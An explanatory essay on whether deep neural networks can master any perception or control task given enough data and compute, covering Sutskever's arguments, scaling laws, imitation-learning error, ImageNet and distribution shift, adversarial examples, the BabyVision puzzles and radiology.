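# Can deep neural networks solve any perception or control task given enough data and compute?

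## What the claim says and how it could be true or false

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training a network means adjusting its weights until its outputs match a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Since 2012, deep networks have become the standard tool for recognising images and speech, and engineers now use them to drive cars and move robot arms.

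A perception task is to turn sensor input, such as images or sound, into a correct description or label, as in naming the bird in a photograph. A control task is to choose actions over time so that a body or vehicle reaches a goal, as in riding a bicycle, where each action changes what the sensors pick up next. Some researchers believe that a large enough network, given enough data and computing power, will master any perception or control task that a person can do. Others think that some tasks need information, built-in structure, sensors or a level of reliability that more data will not supply, or will supply only with an absurd amount of resources. The boldest early statements of the optimistic view come from Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and later co-founded OpenAI.

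### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, wrote that deep networks work well whenever large labelled training sets are available. He made stronger claims in lectures. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports that in talks he and his Google colleague Jeff Dean were confident that large ten-layer networks could match people at any perception task that takes 0.1 seconds, and a footnote adds the condition that there be enough training data. The strongest wording is that "success is guaranteed" if the network, the labelled dataset and the budget for graphics chips are all "large enough". It appears in course slides that Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *Success is the only possible outcome*, adapted from Sutskever's own, so the exact words may be Guerzhoy and Zhang's.

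Sutskever gave the full argument for this in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post from January 2015. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times per second, and people can recognise an object or a face, or read an emotion, in about 0.1 seconds. A neuron can fire only about ten times in that period, so the brain does these tasks in about ten steps, with a vast number of neurons working in parallel at each step. A layer of an artificial network is also a single step in which many simple units work in parallel. So a big ten-layer network with the right weights can do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds. The network doesn't have to be astronomically large, because the brain isn't.

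This shows only that a network with the right weights exists. To find it, Sutskever relied on gradient descent, which worked in practice, and on a counting argument about data from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. If a learner picks one function from a finite set of M, its error on the training examples will be close to its error on new ones once the number of training examples exceeds log M by a modest factor. A network with W weights, each a 32-bit number, can take at most 2^(32W) forms, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 32W. For ten million weights, about 320 million labelled examples would therefore be enough, or 40 million if only about four bits of each weight matter. These figures are often large overestimates. The argument also holds only if new cases come from the same source as the training examples, which is not true in control tasks.

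Sutskever used "guaranteed" as shorthand for a bet that a pattern he had seen many times would continue, and he hedged it. He wrote that the step from real neurons to artificial ones was "not scientific fact", since real neurons might be much more powerful (or much less). He also thought it impossible to predict whether a deep network would solve a given problem. In a 2015 podcast, whose transcript appears in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he said that there were "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever" that training would succeed, and that its success was an empirical fact that theory did not explain. He told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that a very large network with a lot of data would "almost necessarily succeed", but added that it might not solve the problem perfectly.

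The argument also has a gap that Sutskever did not dwell on in 2015. The ten steps describe a brain using a skill it already has. They don't show how much experience or evolution went into acquiring it. Ten years later, this was his worry. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he still had great faith in what networks could learn. When Patel doubted that a model could learn to judge its own progress halfway through a long problem, Sutskever replied that there was "nothing deep learning can't do". But he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Robots, for example, can become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, but he said that getting one to pick up a new skill in the real world as fast as a person does seemed "very out of reach". Teenagers,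 by contrast, learn to drive in about ten hours. He thought evolution might explain some of that, since animals have been seeing and moving for a very long time, and he again raised the possibility that human neurons compute more than people assume.

### Four readings of "can solve"

The Sutskever of 2015 and the Sutskever of 2025 don't contradict each other, because "a network can solve this task" has at least four meanings, each more demanding than the one before:

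1. Existence: some setting of the weights does the task.
2. Learning: training finds such a setting from a finite amount of data.
3. Cost: someone can get that data, and pay for the computing, at a bearable price.
4. Reliability: the trained system fails rarely enough for people to use it.

The neuron argument is about whether a network that can do the task exists. The slogan about guaranteed success is about whether training will find such a network, and its words "large enough" set aside how much data and compute that takes. The complaint that models need far more data than people do is about that amount. Whether a network is reliable enough depends on the job as well as the network. A one percent error rate is acceptable for labeling pictures in a photo album but not for recognizing red lights in a car. In much of the disagreement over robots, one person claims that a network can do the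 task or learn it, another denies that it can do so reliably or with a practical amount of data and compute, and both can be right.

### A network exists

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists for any continuous function f on a bounded set of inputs. Given any tolerance ε above zero, there is a network with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) whose output g(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε for every input x in the set. The network computes g(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ), where m is the number of hidden units, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the w's, b's and c's are the weights. The theorem holds for almost any nonlinear σ that engineers would use.

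The theorem does not prove that networks can learn anything, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It gives no useful limit on m, no method for finding the weights, and no estimate of how many examples that would take. As Gradient Flow noted, the single-layer construction needs roughly one neuron for every possible input, which amounts to a lookup table. Depth can greatly reduce the number of neurons. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, proved that a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2^n neurons to multiply n numbers, which is more than a million for 20 numbers. A deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, so the number of neurons it needs grows only in proportion to n.

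The theorem also assumes that the input determines the right answer, and physical tasks can violate this assumption. For example, a closed box full of books and an empty one can look identical but need different grips. A network that receives only a photograph must give the same answer for both, however large it is and however many photographs it was trained on. To choose the right grip, it needs another sensor or a chance to touch the box first, as a person would lift a corner to feel the weight.

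Even where a suitable small network exists, training may not find it. Sutskever himself gave a clear example, the parity problem, which involves determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A small network that computes parity is easy to design by hand, but when Sutskever tried to train one, he succeeded with strings of 25 and 29 bits and never with 31. He suspected that gradient descent first learns simple correlations between input and output, then builds the complicated ones on top of them. Parity has no simple correlations to start from. He added that his failure didn't prove the task impossible.

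### Why learning works at all

If the claim is about learning, the best-known negative results are the no-free-lunch theorems. They show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, and no better than guessing. For example, suppose the input is three bits and the answer is yes or no. There are eight possible inputs, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. If a learner has seen the right answers for seven of the inputs, exactly two rules fit those answers, and they disagree about the eighth input. If all rules are equally likely, the seven examples give no information about the eighth answer, so no learning algorithm can do better than guess it.

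Taken at face value, this would refute any claim about "any task". It also contradicts Sutskever's remark to Simonite, in *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, that deep learning makes no assumptions about the nature of problems, since deep learning must make some assumptions to generalise at all.

The claim escapes this objection because the tasks people care about are nothing like a random draw from all possible rules. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. Nearly all long strings of bits have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in a thousand can shrink by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs. Photographs, speech and their labels are among the rare orderly cases that compress a great deal, and the paper argues that neural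 networks favour orderly solutions too.

Lin and colleagues described this order in terms of properties familiar from physics. Images have symmetry, in that a cat moved to the left of the picture is still a cat. They have locality, in that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. They are also compositional, with edges making up shapes and shapes making up objects. The 2025 thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* likewise attributes the success of deep learning to two principles, locality and compositionality. Engineers build some of this structure into networks by hand. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about whether they should, and it comes up again in the 2025 debate among roboticists.

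This reply to no free lunch is convincing, but it is an observation about the world and doesn't guarantee that the next task will be learnable. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) cautions that a task on images need not be compositional just because images are, since the function to learn depends on the question as well as the picture. It concludes only that local algorithms are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. That is fairly encouraging for a claim about seeing, hearing and moving, but parity is a reason for caution. One can compute parity by combining bits in pairs, and then the results in pairs, so it has the layered structure that lets a small deep network represent it. Sutskever still got stuck at 31 bits, which shows that such structure doesn't ensure that gradient descent will find the network.

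### What more data buys

When researchers train networks on more and more data, the error often falls along a smooth curve that they can fit with a short formula, a scaling law:

L = E + A·N^(-a)

L is the error on new test cases. N is the number of training examples here, though the researchers fit the same form to model size and computing power. A is the size, at N = 1, of the part of the error that increasing N can remove. The exponent a is a positive number, usually below 1, that determines how fast that part shrinks as N grows. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large N becomes.

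Suppose first that E = 0 and that L is the share of attempts that fail. To cut failures tenfold, N must grow by a factor k for which k^(-a) = 1/10, so k = 10^(1/a). If a = 0.5, that is 100 times the data. If a = 0.2, it is 100,000 times. Each further tenfold cut multiplies the bill by the same factor again:

| Exponent a | Data for 10 times fewer failures | For 100 times fewer | For 1,000 times fewer |
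|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1 million times |
| 0.2 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times | 1 quadrillion times |

Suppose a robot fails on one attempt in ten after training on 1,000 hours of demonstrations, and its owner wants one failure in a hundred. If the exponent is 0.5, the owner needs 100,000 hours, which a well-funded company could collect. If it is 0.2, the owner needs 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous recording by a single robot. The learning reading is true in both cases, but whether the cost reading is true depends on the exponent, which has to be measured for robots (the measurements are in the section on fine assembly).

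If E is above zero, more data and compute cannot push the error below E. A robot with E = 0.02 will still fail at least two times in a hundred, however much data of the same kind is added. The box with the hidden weight is a typical source of such an error, and contradictory labels are another. But E depends on the sensors, network and training data together, so an engineer who adds a touch sensor gets a new curve with a new E. E is also estimated by fitting a curve to measurements. If the measurements are noisy and cover a narrow range of N, a curve that flattens towards a floor can look the same as one that keeps falling slowly, so people can make opposite predictions from the same data.

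How far developers can move along the curve depends on where their data comes from. The newsletter Construction Physics compares the data available for language models and robots. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of good accessible text at around 300 trillion. Developers of language models could therefore increase their data about a thousandfold before running out. In the formula with E = 0, a thousandfold increase cuts the error about 32-fold if a = 0.5 and only fourfold if a = 0.2. Robot developers began with no such stock. They usually collect data by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the task while a computer records everything. Each hour of this occupies both a robot and a worker, and only a fraction of the recordings turns out to be useful. Simulated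 practice is far cheaper, but simulators reproduce soft or deformable objects badly. Working robots could eventually record large amounts of their own experience, though much of it would repeat the same motion in the same place and add little.

### Why control is harder than perception

An image classifier that mislabels one photograph can still label the next one correctly, but a control task requires a long series of correct decisions. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, then 100 steps in a row succeed with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete all 100 steps 99% of the time, the system needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step. It must therefore fail one hundredth as often at each step, which takes 10,000 times the data if a = 0.5, as the table above shows.

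Real tasks depart from the independence assumption in both directions. A robot that notices a failed grasp can try again. If it catches every failure and retries once, with the same 1% chance of failing, its chance of failing at a step drops to 1 in 10,000, and its overall success rises from 37% to 99% without any better perception. This explains why people can be clumsy at each step and still reliably get the dishes washed. Retrying only works when the robot can detect and undo the failure, as it can when it drops a sock but not when it drops a glass and breaks it.

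In a control task, one error can cause the next. Imitation learning, for example, trains a model to copy recorded demonstrations. Recordings of a good driver show a car in the middle of its lane. If a small error takes the model's car towards the edge, its next error is likely to be bigger, because it has few examples of that situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the result this way: a model that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. This is because the chance of a first slip is at most about Tε, and a slip can spoil every remaining step, of which there are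 up to T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a model that recovered at once from each slip would average 0.1 mistakes per run, compared with ten in the worst case. Revealing this difference takes a closed-loop test, where the model's own actions determine what it sees next, because an open-loop test only compares the model's predictions with recorded behaviour.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model drives, the expert supplies the correct action for every situation the model reached, and the model trains again with those corrections added to the training set. After enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T². This improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the model's mistakes within a few steps. If a single mistake ruins the run even for an expert, most of the improvement in the guarantee is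 lost.

For robots, later theoretical results were first more pessimistic and then more optimistic. The older results suit discrete choices, such as the next word or the next chess move, where a learner can be exactly right most of the time. A steering angle or a joint position is continuous, so a learner is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that in this setting the error in execution can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For smooth, predictable imitators, this can happen even when the expert is also smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two possible systems that look the same in the demonstrations, but where imitating the expert well in one means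 destabilising the other. In a simulation of such a hard case, doing nothing eventually beat every learned controller, because the system settled down when left alone. If the system may be unstable to begin with, no algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid the exponential growth.

If each step multiplies an existing error by 1.05, the error grows by a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. More demonstrations can still offset this by shrinking the error that gets multiplied, but with a = 0.5 this takes about 17,000 times as many, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the task. So imitation might be possible in principle but require too many demonstrations to be practical.

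Roboticists were already using ways around the theorem. One is action chunking, in which the model commits to a short sequence of movements and carries it out before it looks again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent the exponential growth of errors when the underlying system is stable. Less feedback helps because a slightly wrong model that reacts at every instant can amplify its own errors, whereas a robot arm with an ordinary position controller damps them out if the model briefly stops reacting. For systems without this stability, the same paper adds random noise to the expert's movements during recording, so that the data contains small deviations and recoveries from them. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't need an expert to correct the model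 afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues model the error on the demonstrations as a power law with no irreducible term. This is reasonable for their setting because the learner observes the full state of the system and the expert always does the same thing in the same state. A robot that views a kitchen through two cameras has neither a full view of the state nor a perfectly consistent expert. Compounding error undermines the idea that more data of any kind is enough, because a modest number of recordings that include recoveries can be more useful than a much larger number of flawless ones. It does not prove that networks cannot learn control.

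### Chollet and the word "any"

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, accepted that networks can reach any level of skill at any task if they are given enough examples to cover the situations that can arise. But he denied that we can infer much about the learner from this, because a developer can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or unlimited hand-coded knowledge. His example is a table that stores situations with the right action for each and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. A dense enough table can play any video game, but it has learned nothing it could use in a different game, and adding more entries doesn't improve its ability to cope with novelty.

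Sutskever had used the same example four years earlier, for the opposite purpose. He wrote that nearest-neighbour lookup can solve any problem by memorising every answer, but only with exponential resources that the physical universe will never provide, and that deep networks were interesting because they needed so much less. The two men agree about the table but differ on how closely a deep network resembles it. Chollet thought in 2019 that the resemblance was close. He gave full self-driving as a task for which dense coverage was impractical, citing a result that 30 million training situations had not been enough for plain imitation. His complaint about efficiency holds up better than his description of the technology, since large models now do many things nobody specifically trained them to do. In Patel's interview, Sutskever compared current models to a student who becomes one of the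 best competitive programmers after practising for 10,000 hours. He said a second student, who does very well after 100 hours, will probably have the better career.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion reduces to any such thing, but one can share that doubt and still accept his point about skill gained through data. For robots, the definition matters much less than an ambiguity in "any task". The phrase may mean that for each task somebody names, a network will learn it given some amount of data. Or it may mean that a single system will cope with whatever task it meets, including those nobody named beforehand. The first claim could be true of every task on Earth and the second still false, because each new task would need its own round of data collection.

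Many tasks with a single name, such as driving, are open-ended. Chollet distinguished local generalisation, or handling new examples of a known and well-sampled task, from broad generalisation, which covers a whole field of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee. His examples of broad generalisation included driving anywhere and a test suggested by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which is to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A company can train a network to make coffee in one particular kitchen with a few thousand demonstrations. To train it for Wozniak's test, the company would have to sample kitchens until the next one held no surprises, and the number required depends on how well the network generalises from the kitchens it has already seen.

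## Image recognition since 2012

Deep networks first made Sutskever's claim believable with their results on photographs. Researchers have also tested networks far more thoroughly on unfamiliar photographs than in unfamiliar kitchens. The main test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. In a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million of these pictures in 1,000 categories, then tested them on new pictures. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right category was not among the program's five best guesses.

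The winner of the 2011 ImageNet contest had an error of about 26%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton entered an eight-layer network with about 60 million weights and got 15.3%. The runner-up, which did not use a deep network, got 26.2%. Within two years nearly every serious entrant had switched to deep networks. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017, when the contest ended. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, tested himself after practising on the categories and got 5.1%. Newspapers took this as the human level and announced that machines had passed it. But the categories include about 120 breeds of dog, so the test measured specialist knowledge as well as eyesight.

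### Hundreds of times more pictures

The contest kept the training set fixed, so the progress came from better networks and faster chips. Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, changed the amount of data instead. They used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection about 250 times the size of the contest's training set, with about 20% of its labels wrong according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). They first trained a network on this collection (pretraining), which took two months on 50 graphics chips, and then trained it further on smaller sets for particular tasks (fine-tuning).

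On COCO, a test of finding and naming objects in everyday scenes, the network scored 3.3 points higher out of 100 than one pretrained on ImageNet. On a similar test, PASCAL VOC, the gain was about 5 points. Sun and colleagues found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. If that held from ImageNet to JFT-300M, each tenfold increase added about 1.4 points on COCO. They saw signs that making networks bigger was helping less, but no sign that more data had stopped helping.

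Four years later, Zhai and colleagues increased the training set to 3 billion pictures in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Their largest one had about 2 billion weights, and its top-ranked label was correct for 90.45% of ImageNet's test pictures. The survey *Vision Transformer* (2022) also reports that it scored 84.86% after fine-tuning on only ten labelled pictures per category, or 10,000 in all. That is far better than the 2012 winner did with 1.2 million. Pretraining therefore greatly reduces the data needed for a new task, although the pretraining itself used 3 billion pictures.

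Zhai and colleagues fitted the error with a formula that levels off at both ends. With C for computing power and the other letters as in the scaling law above, it is

L = E + A·(C + d)^(-a)

The constant d flattens the curve at low compute, because a barely trained network can't do worse than guess. The curve approaches the irreducible error E, which was above zero, at high compute.

Some of that remaining error comes from ImageNet's labels. Many of its pictures show several objects but carry only one label, and some labels are wrong. Other researchers later relabelled the test pictures to allow every correct answer. Zhai and colleagues list scores on both versions. An older network scored 87.54% with the original labels, nearly three points below their own network, but 90.54% with the new labels, compared with 90.81% for theirs. Much of the late progress on the original labels may therefore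 have come from learning which of several right answers the labellers tended to choose.

### New photographs of the same things

Networks can become less accurate under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested about the mildest shift imaginable. They collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing networks on it. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points.

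The ranking of the networks hardly changed between the old test pictures and the new ones, and each point of improvement on the old set went with more than one point on the new set. If years of competition had tuned the networks to the old pictures, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones. The progress was therefore real, but the new pictures were slightly harder. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the 11.7-point drop to a statistical bias in how the new pictures had been selected, leaving only 3.6 points unexplained. However, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people in the same year and found them equally accurate on both sets, so whatever made the new pictures harder affected only the networks.

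Broader training data helped a lot. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web together with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. It can therefore attempt ImageNet zero-shot, meaning without training on examples of that task. OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, which happened to have the same accuracy on the original test. It also ran both on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places:

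| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |

CLIP closed about half the gap on the re-collected set and nearly all of it on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet result matters more for a household robot, which will often see a chair lying on its side. Zhai and colleagues' transformer, trained on 3 billion labelled pictures, scored 83.3% on the re-collected set and 70.5% on ObjectNet.

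ResNet-101 made 1.5 times as many mistakes on the re-collected pictures as on the original ones (35.7% against 23.8%). The big transformer made far fewer on both, but its ratio was 1.7 (16.7% against 9.6%). More data had lowered both error rates without bringing them proportionally closer. A company that measures a failure rate of one in a thousand on its own test pictures therefore can't assume the same rate for its customers' pictures.

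### Rare things

CLIP's results seemed to show that a network could recognise things it had never been taught. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) checked how often such things appeared in the training data of CLIP-like models. For each of about 4,000 concepts, they counted the pictures with matching captions and compared the counts with the models' zero-shot accuracy on 17 classification tests, which covered subjects such as birds, aircraft, food and satellite images. They also tested models that find or generate pictures from a description.

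Accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its count:

accuracy = α + β·log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of training pictures of the concept, and α and β are fitted constants. If β were 10 points, a model that recognises a certain tool 40% of the time after 100 pictures would need 100,000 pictures of that tool to reach 70% and 10 million to reach 90%. The line must bend before it reaches 100%, so it shouldn't be extrapolated too far, but it held across the measured range. It also held after controlling for how similar the training pictures were to the test pictures.

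This is a serious problem for the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. JFT-300M has 2 million pictures of flowers, but *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* reports that more than 2,000 of the dataset's 18,291 categories have fewer than 20 pictures each. Doubling the dataset would add 2 million pictures of flowers but at most 20 pictures to each of those categories. Developers can do better by searching for rare things deliberately, if they know what to look for.

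Later work supports both sides. In 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted web data into natural photographs and drawings or other renditions, and trained CLIP models on one kind at a time. These models were much worse than the original CLIP at recognising objects in styles missing from their training data, so much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles had come from examples of those styles in its own data. In 2025, however, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP on pictures with combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data, and could predict its accuracy from how often each object appeared there separately. This supports the optimists, because there are vastly more combinations of objects than objects. If a network can combine familiar objects, its developers need to cover only the individual objects in the training data.

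### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, including Sutskever, found that they could make a network misclassify almost any picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. To make one, an attacker uses the same mathematics as in training but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this while keeping the total change to each pixel below a limit.

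One explanation of why this works is that many tiny changes add up. If a single unit computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from the n numbers in a picture, and the attacker changes each number by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so if the weights are of similar size, the attack moves the sum by 3,072 times the effect of one change. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by only about 55 times the effect of one change (the square root of 3,072), which is also why networks can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail under attack.

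The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training picture and teaches the network the correct label for the result. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked out how much more resources could improve this defence. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as horse and truck, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The best networks correctly label nearly 100% of the unaltered pictures, but the record under attack stood at about 71%.

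"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" (2024) presented a scaling law for image classifiers trained to resist pictures altered to fool them. Since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, the researchers produced up to 300 million more with image generators, then trained networks of many sizes on various amounts of this data. The law has one term for the size of the network, one for the number of pictures and an irreducible error that depends on the quality of the generated pictures. It helped the researchers choose a better balance between size and data, and their best network classified 73.71% of altered pictures correctly. The law also predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, at least a hundred million times what the record network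 needed. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for the cause of the ceiling. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network. Average human accuracy on the whole test was 90.46%, assuming people would label all the other pictures correctly. This was almost the same as the predicted ceiling. In 727 of the pictures, the attack had changed what the picture showed, so people could no longer recognise a horse, for example, or saw another animal instead. No network could score 100% on the test because some of its labels were now wrong. Without those 727 pictures, the network scored 79.49% and people about 96%.

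Three colleagues are a small sample, and people might do worse against attacks designed for them, since these attacks targeted the network. Even so, the irreducible error seems to come from the test and not from a limit on what networks can learn. The cost of training is a more serious problem. People recognise most of the altered pictures at a glance, so by the 0.1-second argument a suitable network exists, but nobody could afford to train it with the methods of 2024.

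Better methods may change this, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest what those methods would have to achieve. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a particular category, such as a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. Photographs of one category vary in about 10 to 20 directions. For a standard network, the "cats" varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and nearly all of them looked like noise to a person. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every picture, including every picture of a dog, so a small change to a dog picture is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

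Training on web-scale data made little difference. The figure for CLIP was more than 135,000 directions out of 150,528, and it stayed about the same when Salvatore and colleagues replaced the description with gibberish. This suggests that the problem comes mostly from how the network treats pixel patterns that no camera produces, and has little to do with cats. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions, as the theory predicts, though even the most resistant were still far from human perception. The evidence that the regions' size causes the weakness is suggestive but not conclusive, because it consists of this correlation and a simplified geometric model. A causal link would explain why more photographs don't help, since they provide almost no information about the images in between.

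This weakness matters only where someone has a reason to exploit it. People have reasons to fool content filters and face recognition at borders, but not software that organizes photo albums. Strong Go programs turned out to have a similar weakness.

### Puzzles for small children

By the mid-2020s most research on vision had moved to multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in words. These models did well on university-level questions about diagrams and medical images. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 388 puzzles of the kind found in books for children under 12. The puzzles involve following a tangled line to its end, finding the odd one out, counting stacked blocks or picking the piece that fits a gap.

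The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. On block counting, no model scored above 20.5%, and the adults made no mistakes. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to groups of children. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These age comparisons are only approximate because the children all came from one school population and the test was short.

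In their written reasoning, the models described shapes in words, such as "a protrusion on the left", and compared the descriptions. This led to errors because two slightly different outlines can easily get the same description. The models also often continued along the wrong line where two lines crossed.

Scores rose quickly during 2026. The later figures come from model developers, who often let the model write and run Python code while it works on a puzzle:

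| Reported | Model | Without code | With code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | | Chen and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Best of five models | 51.6% | 80.2% | Kimi |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | 90.5% | Kimi |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | Qwen |

(Kimi and Qwen are Chinese model families from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The two April figures are the best in each column and belong to different models.)

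The best models score within four points of adults when they can use code, which lets them enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or solve a maze with a standard search procedure. This is a fair way to solve a puzzle, since people also take longer than 0.1 seconds over a maze and trace it with a finger. But the scores without code are a better measure of the network's own vision, because they exclude help from ordinary software.

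Those scores also improved, and model size can't be the reason. In January a Qwen model with 235 billion weights scored 22.2%, and Chen and colleagues suspected that more weights alone would not fix the problem. In August the Qwen model in the table scored almost three times as much with 27 billion. Its immediate predecessor was the same size and had scored 28.9%, so something in the training had changed, but Qwen does not say what. The model's vision may have improved generally, or it may have trained on similar puzzles, which are easy to produce in large numbers once a test has become popular. Training on such puzzles would be an example of what Chollet called buying skill with data.

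Other tests suggest that models still have gaps in basic vision. On a private test of elementary perception by Kimi's developers, the best model in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, though the developers gave no human score for comparison. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra* compares two newer models on the company's own five vision tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 83.4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 74.7% and came 14th of 63 models, so a leading general model is not necessarily among the best at vision tasks.

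### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would be better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Reading scans seemed an ideal task for a neural network because the input is a digital image, the output is a diagnosis, and hospitals have millions of old scans with written reports.

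Networks became good at reading particular kinds of medical scan. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, which flag findings such as possible strokes, broken bones and lung nodules. Some of the best evidence comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, a program scored one group's mammograms for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the rest. Compared with the group screened normally, this group had 29% more cancers detected and needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

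Demand for radiologists grew anyway. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Vacancy rates were also at a record high, and radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. A medical graduate who ignored Hinton's advice in 2016 would have finished the usual five years of training in 2021 and had no trouble finding work.

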